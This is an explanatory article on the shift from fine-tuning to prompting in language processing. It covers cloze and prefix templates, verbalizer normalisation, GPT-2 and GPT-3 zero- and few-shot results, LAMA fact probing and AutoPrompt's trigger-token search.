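# Pre-train, prompt, predict: how prompting displaced task-specific fine-tuning in language processing

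## Fine-tuning, and the procedure offered in its place

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including programs that translate, answer questions, or sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. From about 2018, engineers usually built such programs in two stages. They pre-trained a general model on a very large amount of raw text, then fine-tuned it by training it further on examples that people had labelled for one task. By 2021, a growing number of researchers were reducing or skipping fine-tuning. They wrote the task as unfinished text, called a prompt, and had the pre-trained model complete it. For example, to classify a film review without any labelled reviews, a researcher can add "It was" and a blank to the end of the review. If the model gives "great" a higher probability than "terrible" in the blank, the review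 is probably favourable.

### Language models and pre-training

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The most common kind takes the text so far and gives a probability to every word that might come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller shares for other words. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive word in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, written P(x). The same model can write text by repeatedly choosing a word, adding it to the end and predicting again. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.

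Pre-training needs no labels because the text already contains the answers. The training program hides a word, the model outputs probabilities for it, and the program adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to give the hidden word a higher probability next time. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can learn this way. Predicting the end of "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and predicting the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" takes a fact about literature. A model that trains on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may also learn to associate professors with male pronouns. A model that has had only this training, and none in following instructions, is called a base model.

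Two base models from 2018 set the pattern for the years after. OpenAI's GPT-1, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues presented in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, learned to predict the next token from left to right, using more than 7,000 unpublished books. Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018), was trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, swapped a tenth of them for random tokens and left another tenth unchanged. The model then predicted the original tokens from the words on both sides. This is a fill-in-the-blank test, or cloze task, a name that goes back to a 1953 paper by Taylor, as Jurafsky and Martin note. A masked model like BERT can use context on both sides of a word, which helps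 in judging a text, but engineers generally don't use one to write running text.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

Suppose the task is to label film reviews positive or negative. With BERT, the review goes in with a special marker at the front, and for that marker the network produces a vector h, a list of 1,024 numbers in the larger version of the model. The engineer adds a new output layer, a matrix W with one row per label, filled at the start with random numbers. Multiplying W by h gives one score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

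P(y | x) = softmax(W h)

Here x is the review and y is its label. For each review, training raises the probability of the correct label by changing W and all the pre-trained weights together. Devlin and colleagues went through each labelled dataset three times in batches of 32. Anyone starting from the pre-trained model could reproduce any of their results in an hour or less on a single specialised Google processor.

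The method worked very well for its time. On GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, BERT scored 80.5 against GPT-1's 72.8, and GPT-1 had already beaten the earlier systems. Pre-training accounts for much of this performance. When Radford and colleagues trained GPT-1's network on the labelled tasks without pre-training, its average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

Labeling the data was the expensive part of fine-tuning. The GLUE training sets run from about 2,500 examples to 392,000, and fine-tuning had trouble with the small ones. On the smallest, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another), GPT-1 got 56.0% right, below the 61.7% of an older system. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning their larger model on small datasets was sometimes unstable, so they ran it several times from different random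 starts and kept the best run. Part of the cause is the new layer that fine-tuning adds. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) counted 2,048 new parameters for a two-label task on RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, and noted that it is hard to learn that many from, say, 32 examples.

The other drawback is that every task needs its own model. A copy of BERT fine-tuned to sort reviews doesn't answer questions, so that task needs a second copy, fine-tuned from the same original weights. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

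These complaints persist. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues still write in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients* (2026) that fine-tuning "dominates task adaptation". They note that each new task requires a training run, a search for a good learning rate, labelled data held back for choosing between versions, and a stored copy of the weights or of an add-on module. They add that a large model fine-tuned on a small dataset can collapse into giving the same answer to every input.

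### The three steps of prompting

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), the survey that gave the new procedure its name, starts with what each kind of training estimates. A fine-tuned classifier learns P(y|x; θ), the probability of an output y given an input x, where θ stands for the weights. It can learn this only from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A language model learns P(x; θ), the probability of the text itself, and can learn it from any text. Prompting is a way to get y from a model that has learned only P(x; θ), and the survey describes it in three steps.

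The procedure begins by adding the prompt. A template is a fixed wording with a slot [X] for the input and a slot [Z] for the answer, such as "[X] Overall, it was a [Z] movie." If x is "I love this movie.", filling the input slot gives the prompt x′:

"I love this movie. Overall, it was a [Z] movie."

Next comes the answer search. Let Z be the set of permitted answers, perhaps "excellent", "good", "OK", "bad" and "horrible". The program puts each candidate z into the slot, has the language model compute the probability of the resulting text, and keeps the best one:

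ẑ = the z in Z that maximises P(f_fill(x′, z); θ)

where f_fill is simply the operation of putting z in the slot. For translation or summarising, Z is the whole language, and the program lets the model generate an answer instead of going through a list.

The last step is answer mapping, which turns ẑ into the output ŷ. In translation, the answer is already the output. In classification, someone has to decide which label each answer word stands for, such as "excellent" for very positive and "horrible" for very negative. Much of the literature uses terms from Schick and Schütze's *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020), where a template is a "pattern" and the answer mapping is a "verbalizer".

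A language model can be used to compare candidate answers by the probability it gives the whole text with each one filled in. When the slot is at the end, that probability is P(x′) × P(z | x′). P(x′) is the same for every candidate, so comparing whole texts is equivalent to comparing the probabilities of the next word. For one-token answers, a single run of the model gives all of these probabilities. When the slot is in the middle, a left-to-right model has to run on the whole text once per candidate, because the choice of candidate also affects the probabilities of the words after the slot. A masked model avoids these repeated runs by giving probabilities for the slot directly.

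That is why the choice of prompt shape depends on the type of model. A cloze prompt has its blank inside the text and suits masked models such as BERT, which are pre-trained to fill in blanks. A prefix prompt stops where the answer should begin and suits left-to-right models such as GPT, as well as tasks that call for longer answers. The templates below are from Liu and colleagues.

| Task | Template | Possible answers | Shape |
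|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | [X] Overall, it was a [Z] movie. | good, fantastic, boring | cloze |
| Natural language inference | [X1]? [Z], [X2] | Yes, No | cloze |
| Summarising | [X] TL;DR: [Z] | a summary | prefix |
| Translation | French: [X] English: [Z] | a translation | prefix |

The inference template looks odd but makes more sense when read aloud. "A man is walking his dog? Yes, a man is outdoors" is passable English, and it sounds much stranger with "No" in place of "Yes".

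A cloze prompt needs no new output layer, because pre-training has already set the weights that score "great" against "terrible". It also removes a mismatch in BERT's design by restoring the mask symbol, which appears throughout pre-training but never in ordinary fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues give both points as reasons why prompts help when examples are few, including when the model is then trained through the prompt.

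The idea had already appeared in 2018 as a side experiment. To find out why pre-training helped, Radford and colleagues had GPT-1 do some tasks with no fine-tuning. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of each review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. The scores rose steadily during pre-training, which suggested that next-word prediction was teaching the network things relevant to sentiment. They used the experiment as a diagnostic, and their results table contains only fine-tuned models.

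### A worked example, and what the answer words do to it

For the prompt "I love this movie. Overall, it was a [Z] movie.", a model might give these probabilities for the slot (the numbers are invented): "great" 0.10, "good" 0.06, "bad" 0.05, "terrible" 0.02. The other 0.77 is spread over words like "long" or "French" that have no label.

Liu and colleagues' search step, taken literally, would pick "great" and map it to positive. With several answer words per label it is common to add up instead. Positive gets 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 and negative gets 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. These don't add up to one, because most of the probability went elsewhere, so each is divided by their total, 0.23. That gives 0.16 / 0.23 ≈ 0.70 for positive and 0.07 / 0.23 ≈ 0.30 for negative. In *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020), Schick and Schütze write the same normalisation for the case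 of one word per label:

P(y | x) = p(v(y) | x′) / Σ p(v(y′) | x′)

where v(y) is the answer word for label y, p is the model's probability for that word in the slot, and the sum runs over all labels y′.

Now keep the review, the template and the model exactly as they are and change only the list of answer words.

| Positive words | Negative words | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| great, good | bad, terrible | 0.70 | 0.30 |
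| great | terrible | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| good | bad | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| good | bad, terrible | 0.46 | 0.54 |

In the last row the predicted label flips because one label has more words contributing probability to it, even though the model's word probabilities for the review are unchanged. A person who picks answer words is therefore setting part of the classifier by hand, often without any labelled data to check the choice.

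Gao and colleagues measured a related effect on real reviews. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with the template "It was" plus a blank, using only 16 labelled examples per class, and varied the answer words. Accuracy was 92.7% with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative, and 92.5% with "good" and "bad". It was still 91.5% with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative, but 86.2% with those two reversed, a gap that seems to be unexplained. Swapping the sensible words, so that "terrible" meant positive, gave 83.2%, with results that varied a lot between samples of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reached 81.4%. These figures probably understate how much the words matter without any fine-tuning, since 32 examples were enough to teach the model to use "cat" for a positive review.

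The spelling of an answer word also matters, because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space can be three different tokens in the model's vocabulary. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that the tokenisers of two recent models, LLaDA and Dream, treat "yes" with a leading space as one token but split it into two without the space, which would spoil the score with no error message. The usual remedy is to add up the probabilities of the variants, as in the example above. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for tracing a model's classifications back to features of the input, maps each class to a set of equivalent tokens, adds up their probabilities and normalises over the classes. For yes-or-no questions, *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark that includes current open models, likewise adds the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to those of their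 lower-case forms. For multiple-choice questions, it compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The arithmetic of 2020 is still in regular use, though mostly on models that have since been trained to follow instructions.

### Two open questions

Uddin and colleagues recently compared this procedure with fine-tuning on RoBERTa-large. Prompting the unmodified model and reading off the probabilities of the answer words averaged about 87% on eleven datasets, most of them two-way choices such as positive or negative. Fine-tuning with 512 labelled examples averaged 93%. On six other datasets, which include five-star ratings, grammaticality judgements and sorting into 10 or 14 topics, prompting averaged 59% and fine-tuning 70%. The researchers improved the prompted results by calibrating the scores on training examples and, for some datasets, choosing the prompt's wording by how well it did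 on labelled ones. On this small model from 2019, prompting alone did surprisingly well but clearly worse than fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't cover models a thousand times larger, which few people could afford to fine-tune for every task, or the many methods that use a prompt and also train the weights.

It is harder to tell whether a prompt draws out something the model already knows, as enthusiasts tend to say. The pre-training examples make that plausible, since a model can't reliably finish a sentence about Virginia Woolf without some trace of the fact in its weights. But a prompt could also work because its tokens happen to shift the probabilities in a useful direction. Tianyu Gao raised this doubt about a method called AutoPrompt in *Prompting*, a 2021 essay in The Gradient. AutoPrompt leaves the weights unchanged and searches automatically for the prompt tokens that give the best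 accuracy. The prompts it finds raise accuracy, but many of their tokens make no sense to a human reader. Gao thought it unclear whether such prompts help a model recall knowledge or are just another way of optimising against the training data.

If a prompt works through its meaning, a sensible paraphrase should change the answers very little, and a misleading instruction should make them much worse. If it works through surface patterns, small changes in wording could change the answers a lot, and a misleading prompt might do about as well as an accurate one. The cat-and-dog result doesn't fit either account neatly, because meaningless answer words barely lowered the score but contrary ones lowered it by nearly ten points.

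## GPT-2 and GPT-3: tasks written as text to continue

In June 2018, one research group published a way to write ten different language tasks in a single question-and-answer format. The same month, another published a way to answer common-sense questions without labelled training examples, by comparing the probabilities a language model gave to competing sentences. OpenAI soon combined these ideas in GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), left-to-right models that take a task as text and continue it.

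### Two precursors

In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) rewrote every example in ten public datasets as a question, a context and an answer, and called the collection decaNLP. For translation, the context was an English sentence and the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" For natural language inference, the context was the first text, and the question gave the second text followed by "Entailment, neutral, or contradiction?" For film reviews, the question was "Is this review negative or positive?" (*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, 2022). They trained one network on all ten tasks together, with no part reserved for any of them, so only the wording of the question distinguished the tasks.

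The joint network did about as well overall as ten copies of it each trained on a single task. It scored slightly lower on film reviews (86.4 against 88.1), much higher on extracting relations from text (34.7 against 15.6), and much lower on translation (13.7 against 25.5). The questions made separate output layers unnecessary, but they didn't reduce the need for labels, since the ten training sets together hold almost 1.9 million examples.

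Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, needed no labels at all. They worked on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that grammar alone can't resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. Trinh and Le put each candidate in the pronoun's place and compared two probabilities:

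P("is too big" | "… because the trophy") and P("is too big" | "… because the suitcase")

The answer was the candidate that made the rest of the sentence more probable. This usually worked better than comparing the probabilities of the two whole sentences, because a whole-sentence score also includes the probability of the candidate itself, which the model estimates before it reaches the deciding word.

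A combination of 14 language models got 63.7% of 273 schemas right, compared with 50% for guessing and 52.8% for the best earlier system. The score was modest, and on a test of 273 questions, chance alone can easily move a result by three points in either direction. Trinh and Le also checked which words most influenced the choice. In 97 of 133 cases, the deciding word, such as "big", was among the top two, which they took as a sign of a good grasp of common sense. A commentary published that October, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), alleged three serious flaws in the work and denied that any data-driven method could be a serious model of such reasoning.

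### GPT-2: cues already present in web text

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, started from the observation that a decaNLP example can be written as one string. For translation, the string is an instruction to translate into French, followed by the English text and then the French text. A model that predicts the whole string well must predict the French text from the English, which is translation. In principle, then, a language model can learn to translate from enough strings of this kind, without anyone marking which part is the answer.

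The GPT-2 researchers guessed that ordinary web pages contain examples of language tasks such as translation. They collected the pages behind 45 million links that Reddit users had posted and that had received at least three "karma", a rough sign that someone found the link worthwhile. After cleaning, this left about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. In it they found translations that people had written in passing, such as a quoted remark about the word "perfume": "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" Other pages had a French phrase followed by "which translates as" and the English. A model that can translate is better at predicting the next word in such passages, so training on them encourages it to learn translation.

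To start a task, the researchers ended the input with the kind of cue found on web pages. For summaries, they added "TL;DR:" after a news article. It stands for "too long; didn't read", and internet users often put it before a short version of a long post. For translation, they wrote several pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign. For factual questions, they put some example questions and answers before the new question.

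| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news (word overlap with human summaries) | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article, 32.8 for the best trained system |
| English to French (BLEU, word overlap with human translations) | 5 | slightly more for swapping words one by one using an automatically built dictionary |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without translated pairs |
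| Factual questions, no documents to consult | 4.1% | 30% to 50% for systems that search documents |
| Questions about a given passage (F1, word overlap with the right answer) | 55 | close to 89 for a system built on BERT |

Most of these results were poor, though the cues helped. Without "TL;DR:", the summary score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. The model's having some ability in French was surprising, because the researchers had filtered out pages in other languages and later found only about 10 megabytes of French in the training text. The score of 55 on questions about passages beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, but Radford and colleagues noticed that the model often used shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. They judged GPT-2's performance without task-specific training to be "still far from use-able".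 The results did improve with size, which was encouraging. Of the four sizes they trained, up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), the larger ones did better on nearly everything.

### GPT-3 and a prompt with worked examples

OpenAI continued the trend toward larger models with GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, but nearly the same design. Its largest source of training text was 570 gigabytes. The researchers also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to measure the effect of size alone. They did not fine-tune any of the models and left that to future work.

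They also settled the vocabulary. Radford and colleagues had called their tests zero-shot because the weights stayed fixed, even when the prompt contained solved examples. Brown and colleagues went by the number of solved examples, or demonstrations:

- Zero-shot: the prompt has an instruction in plain language and no demonstrations.
- One-shot: the prompt adds one demonstration, much as a person might explain a job to someone new.
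- Few-shot: the prompt has as many demonstrations as fit, usually between 10 and 100.

The weights don't change in any of the three. Brown and colleagues called the use of demonstrations in this way in-context learning.

Here is a complete few-shot prompt in the format the GPT-3 paper used for LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The sentences are invented and much shorter than the real passages, which need a paragraph of context.

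```
Fill in blank:

The kitchen smelled of yeast. Grandfather was baking ____. -> bread
Tom sold his car to Maria. The keys now belonged to ____. -> Maria
They carried a tent, a stove and two sleeping ____. -> bags
Anna lent Peter an umbrella. Next day he gave it back to ____. ->
```

The model reads all of this as one text and predicts what comes next. In each of the first three lines, an arrow is followed by a single word that completes the sentence, so the most likely continuation of the fourth line is also a single word that completes its sentence, here "Anna". The real test used 15 demonstrations.

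The format solves a problem GPT-2 had on the same test. GPT-2 often gave a word that could sensibly come next but didn't end the sentence, because nothing in a plain passage shows that the next word must be the last. Radford and colleagues worked around this by banning certain common words. The demonstrations in GPT-3's prompt show the requirement without an explicit instruction.

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the researchers compared the probabilities of the candidates, as in the film-review example of the previous section. They gave labels meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" in place of 1 and 0, and usually divided by length so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage. On three multiple-choice datasets they used a ratio instead:

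P(answer | question and demonstrations) / P(answer | "Answer:")

The denominator is the probability of the answer after a bare "Answer:", without the question. Dividing by it removes the advantage of phrases that are likely whatever the question. They used the ratio for those three datasets because it improved scores on the development data, labelled examples set aside for making such choices. Some settings of this nominally few-example method therefore came from more labelled data than the prompt contained.

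### Scores against fine-tuned systems

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for SuperGLUE, which is an average over eight language understanding tasks.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | – | – | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
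| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| ANLI, round 1 (natural language inference) | 34.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 | 73.8 |

GPT-3 did best on tasks that resemble ordinary text prediction. On LAMBADA it beat the previous record by 18 points. Many of the test passages had ended up in its training text, partly because a bug had interfered with the attempt to remove them. When Brown and colleagues rescored the model on only the passages without overlap, its score changed by less than half a point.

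GPT-3 had to answer factual questions from its weights alone, a setting known as closed-book. The best earlier results in the table come from a fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents, and GPT-3 outscored it on TriviaQA. Compared with fine-tuned closed-book models, GPT-3 scored higher on TriviaQA, 71.2% to 60.5%, but 3.2 points lower on WebQuestions and 6.7 points lower on Natural Questions. GPT-2 had scored 4.1% on Natural Questions.

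With 32 demonstrations per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE, against 69.0 for the larger version of BERT, which had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples. But GPT-3 scored higher on only four of the eight tasks. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, it got 92.0% and BERT got 70.6%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 got 49.4%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers tried several phrasings of the WiC prompt, and none worked well.

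GPT-3 also did clearly worse than fine-tuned systems on natural language inference. ANLI has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%, and even few-shot GPT-3 scored barely above that on the first round. On the third round it reached 40.2%, against 48.3% for the best fine-tuned system. The seven smaller models were at chance throughout. GPT-3 did badly on some reading comprehension tests too, with 46.8% on high-school English exam questions where the record was 90.0%.

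Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the failures involve comparing two pieces of text, and they suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design was the cause. BERT can use each sentence to interpret the other, but GPT-3 has to process the first without access to the second. They conjectured that a model of GPT-3's size that could use context in both directions would be better for fine-tuning, but they had no such model to test.

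These comparisons also vary model size and method at the same time. GPT-3 has more than 500 times as many parameters as the BERT model it narrowly beat, and nobody had fine-tuned GPT-3 itself. The scores therefore show that a huge model given a few examples could compete with a small one trained on many, which was a new result in 2020. They don't show whether prompting or fine-tuning works better on the same model.

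### Larger models and more demonstrations

The eight sizes of GPT-3 allow a cleaner comparison because they share a design and training text. Each row below shows a model about ten times the size of the one above it. The SuperGLUE figures come from development data, so the last one differs slightly from the 71.8 given earlier.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE, zero-shot | SuperGLUE, few-shot | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot | Two-digit addition, few-shot |
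|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 | 50.2 | 42.7 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| 13 billion | 54.4 | 66.9 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 100.0 |

On SuperGLUE, demonstrations raised the smallest model's score by about 10 points and the largest model's by 15. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank format halved the smallest model's accuracy and raised the largest model's by 10 points. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot accuracy rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did, though Brown and colleagues warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure. Arithmetic improved much more abruptly. The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of the two-digit sums right, and the largest model got all of them.

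GPT-3 also improved with more demonstrations. On SuperGLUE, the full model overtook the fine-tuned BERT with fewer than eight examples per task, and its score kept rising up to 32 examples, the most that would reliably fit in its context window. Averaged over six translation directions, the first demonstration added about 7 BLEU points, and increasing the number to 64 added another 4. GPT-3 scored 39.2 BLEU translating French into English, compared with 11.5 for GPT-2 on the same test set.

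Adding demonstrations did not always improve GPT-3's results. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 did worse with one demonstration than with none, perhaps because one example is too few to make the pattern clear. Demonstrations made no consistent difference on the original Winograd schemas (88.3% with none, 88.6% with several) and helped little on school science questions. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random from the training data, and later work found that GPT-3's accuracy could change greatly depending on which examples the prompt contained and their order.

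### Why prompting was attractive, and what it cost

Prompting was appealing in practice because one set of weights could serve every task. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a model labels the emotion in the post "I missed the bus today." if "I felt so" and a blank follow it, and translates the post into French if "English:" comes before it and "French:" after. Changing tasks means changing a few words, with no gradient updates to the weights, so a new task can't damage what the model could already do.

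Prompting also let people use a model they didn't have a copy of. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an online interface, to which a program sends text and gets back a continuation. Users didn't need machine-learning hardware or knowledge of how to train a model, but they did need a good prompt, and Liu and colleagues described the search for one as the drawback of the method.

Prompt length was a limitation from the start. GPT-3 can take in at most 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,400 words, and the instruction, the demonstrations, the new input and the answer all have to fit. The researchers had room for 100 demonstrations for unscrambling words, but they used five for one test built on long dialogues about a passage. A company with 5,000 labelled examples could not fit most of them in a prompt.

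The demonstrations also have to be included with every input. If classifying one film review takes a 2,000-token prompt, classifying 10,000 reviews means processing 20 million tokens, almost all of them repeated demonstrations, and OpenAI charged for input tokens as well as output tokens. A fine-tuned BERT processes only the review. Brown and colleagues admitted that models of this size were "expensive and inconvenient" to run. They suggested distillation, in which a large model's outputs are used to train a small one for a single task, but this again requires a separate model for each task.

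OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. Outside researchers could send prompts and see the output, but they couldn't examine the network or change it freely, and they depended on OpenAI for access.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues weren't sure whether GPT-3 learns new skills from the demonstrations in a prompt, as the term "in-context learning" suggests, or only uses them to recognize which of the many tasks in its training text the user has in mind. They described a range from recognizing a task seen in the same form during training, to recognizing a familiar task in a new format, to learning a skill entirely from the prompt. They thought GPT-3's place in this range probably varied by task.

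Translation must depend more on recognizing the task than on learning it from the prompt. A model can't learn French from 64 sentence pairs, so the ability must come from pre-training, and the pairs mostly show the model how to use it.

Their best evidence for learning came from puzzles they invented. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, and the model had to recover the word, so that "r e!c.i p r o.c a/l" should give "reciprocal". GPT-3 solved 8% of these with the instruction alone, 45% with one demonstration, and 67% with 100. Such strings are unlikely to be common in web text, though the researchers couldn't rule this out. The result suggests learning, but the instruction to "unscramble the letters" describes this puzzle poorly, since the letters are already in order. Some of the gain may come from the demonstrations clarifying the task.

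It is less clear whether GPT-3 learned arithmetic during training or from the prompt. A search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems used to test the model found only 17, and many of its wrong answers looked like a failure to carry a one, so it was probably not reciting sums from memory. But it got 77% of two-digit additions right with no demonstrations, so it had most of that ability before the prompt. Adding 50 solved sums to the prompt raised its accuracy to 100%.

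Accuracy alone can't separate the two explanations, because scores would rise with more demonstrations under either one. Other researchers later ran a sharper test by giving the demonstrations random labels to see whether the answers got worse.

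## LAMA: asking a model for facts

It is easier to test whether a prompt draws out something a model has already learned when the prompt asks for a fact, because people can look up the right answer. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), published in the same year as GPT-2, presented a test of this kind called LAMA, short for "language model analysis".

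Computers usually get their facts from a knowledge base, such as Wikidata, a large one that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. A knowledge base stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Filling one from text takes several programs: one finds the names in a sentence, another works out which person or place each name refers to, and another classifies the relation between them. A mistake at any step spoils the result. BERT had already trained on Wikipedia, so Petroni and colleagues tried asking it for facts directly.

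### From stored facts to cloze prompts

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[X] was born in [Z]", put the subject of a stored fact in the first slot and left the second blank. The model then ranked about 21,000 words, those in the vocabulary of every model compared, by their probability in the blank. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the blank correctly. Their main score, precision at one, is the percentage of facts for which the right word ranks first, averaged over relations.

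The facts came from four sources. The largest, T-REx, has 34,039 facts from Wikidata in 41 relations, including capitals, employers and native languages. Google-RE covers where and when people were born and where they died. ConceptNet has common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly". The researchers also reworded 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, as statements with a gap.

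Every answer in LAMA is a single token, which rules out birthplaces such as New York. Longer answers would have required extra settings for generating text, and Petroni and colleagues thought these would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure.

| Facts | Always the most common answer | Extraction system | Extraction system, lenient matching | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
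| T-REx | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | – | – | 15.6 | 19.2 |

The extraction system is a neural network that reads sentences and outputs triples. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences that express the tested facts. With lenient matching, it could get credit whenever it found a relation of the right type in the sentence, even if it had the wrong subject or object. BERT-large nearly equalled the system's score under lenient matching on T-REx and beat it on Google-RE.

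On the SQuAD questions, BERT-large got 17.4% right, and DrQA, a trained system that searches a collection of documents, got 37.5%. The gap narrowed to 57.1% against 63.5% when the right answer only had to be among a system's top ten answers. On relations with one answer in each direction, such as a country and its capital, BERT-large got 74.5%, but it got only 24.3% on relations with many answers in both directions, such as places that share a border.

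Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted from text. A language model needs no human annotation, and people can ask it about any relation they can put into words, not just those on a fixed list. The researchers also argued that their scores were a lower bound, because other templates sometimes worked better. They cautioned that BERT might have reached its answers only by learning which words tend to occur together.

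The first column of the table gives another reason for caution. A program that doesn't use the subject and always gives the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% on T-REx, about two-thirds of BERT-large's score.

### Searching for better wording

If the LAMA scores are a lower bound, better prompts should raise them. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) looked for better prompts in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words that connect them, which turned "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" into "[X] was born in [Z]". They also used a program to translate existing templates into German and back, which can turn "[X] shares a border with [Z]" into "[X] has a common border with [Z]".

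They then compared up to 40 candidate prompts per relation on a separate set of facts with known answers. The best single prompt per relation raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1% on T-REx and BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4%. Weighted combinations of prompts reached 39.6% and 43.9%.

Some small changes of wording had large effects. For a sports player's position, changing "plays in" to "plays at" added 23.2 points. For religion, "[X] who converted to [Z]" scored 60.0 points more than "[X] is affiliated with the [Z] religion". The combination for religion also gave some weight to "[Z] tirthankara [X]", which practically gives the answer because a tirthankara is a spiritual teacher in Jainism.

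Jiang and colleagues could choose only among phrases that people had written or a translation program had produced. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, had a program build prompts out of any tokens at all. Their template for facts is the subject, then five or seven "trigger" tokens, then the blank. Every subject in a relation gets the same trigger tokens, and the program chooses them like this:

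1. It puts the mask symbol in every trigger position.
2. It runs the model on a batch of training facts, such as musicians and the genres they play. It then computes the gradient of log P(y | x′), the log-probability of the correct answer y given the filled-in prompt x′, with respect to the embedding of one trigger token. An embedding is the vector that represents a token inside the model, and the gradient gives the direction in which this vector should move to make the correct answers more probable.
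3. It scores every token w in the vocabulary by the dot product w · ∇ log P(y | x′), where w stands for that token's own embedding. The score estimates how much swapping in the token would help. The program keeps the k tokens with the highest scores, for example 10 or 100.
4. Because the scores are only estimates, it tries each of the k tokens in the prompt on a new batch of facts and keeps the one that gives the correct answers the highest probability.
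5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times, checks each version on facts held back from the search, and returns the best prompt it found.

The search needs access to the model's weights to compute the gradient, so it doesn't work on a model like GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI keeps private. More recent methods search for prompts in ordinary language.

BERT-base scored 43.3% with AutoPrompt's prompts, against 34.1% with the best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues. The improvement was largest where the handwritten template was poor. When asked what genre a musician plays, BERT answered correctly less than 1% of the time with "[X] plays [Z] music" and about 55% of the time with the automatic prompt. For the musician Hall Overton, the automatic prompt was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto" followed by a blank. To keep answers out of the prompts, Shin and colleagues barred AutoPrompt from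 using proper nouns or any token that was an answer in the training facts. They concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

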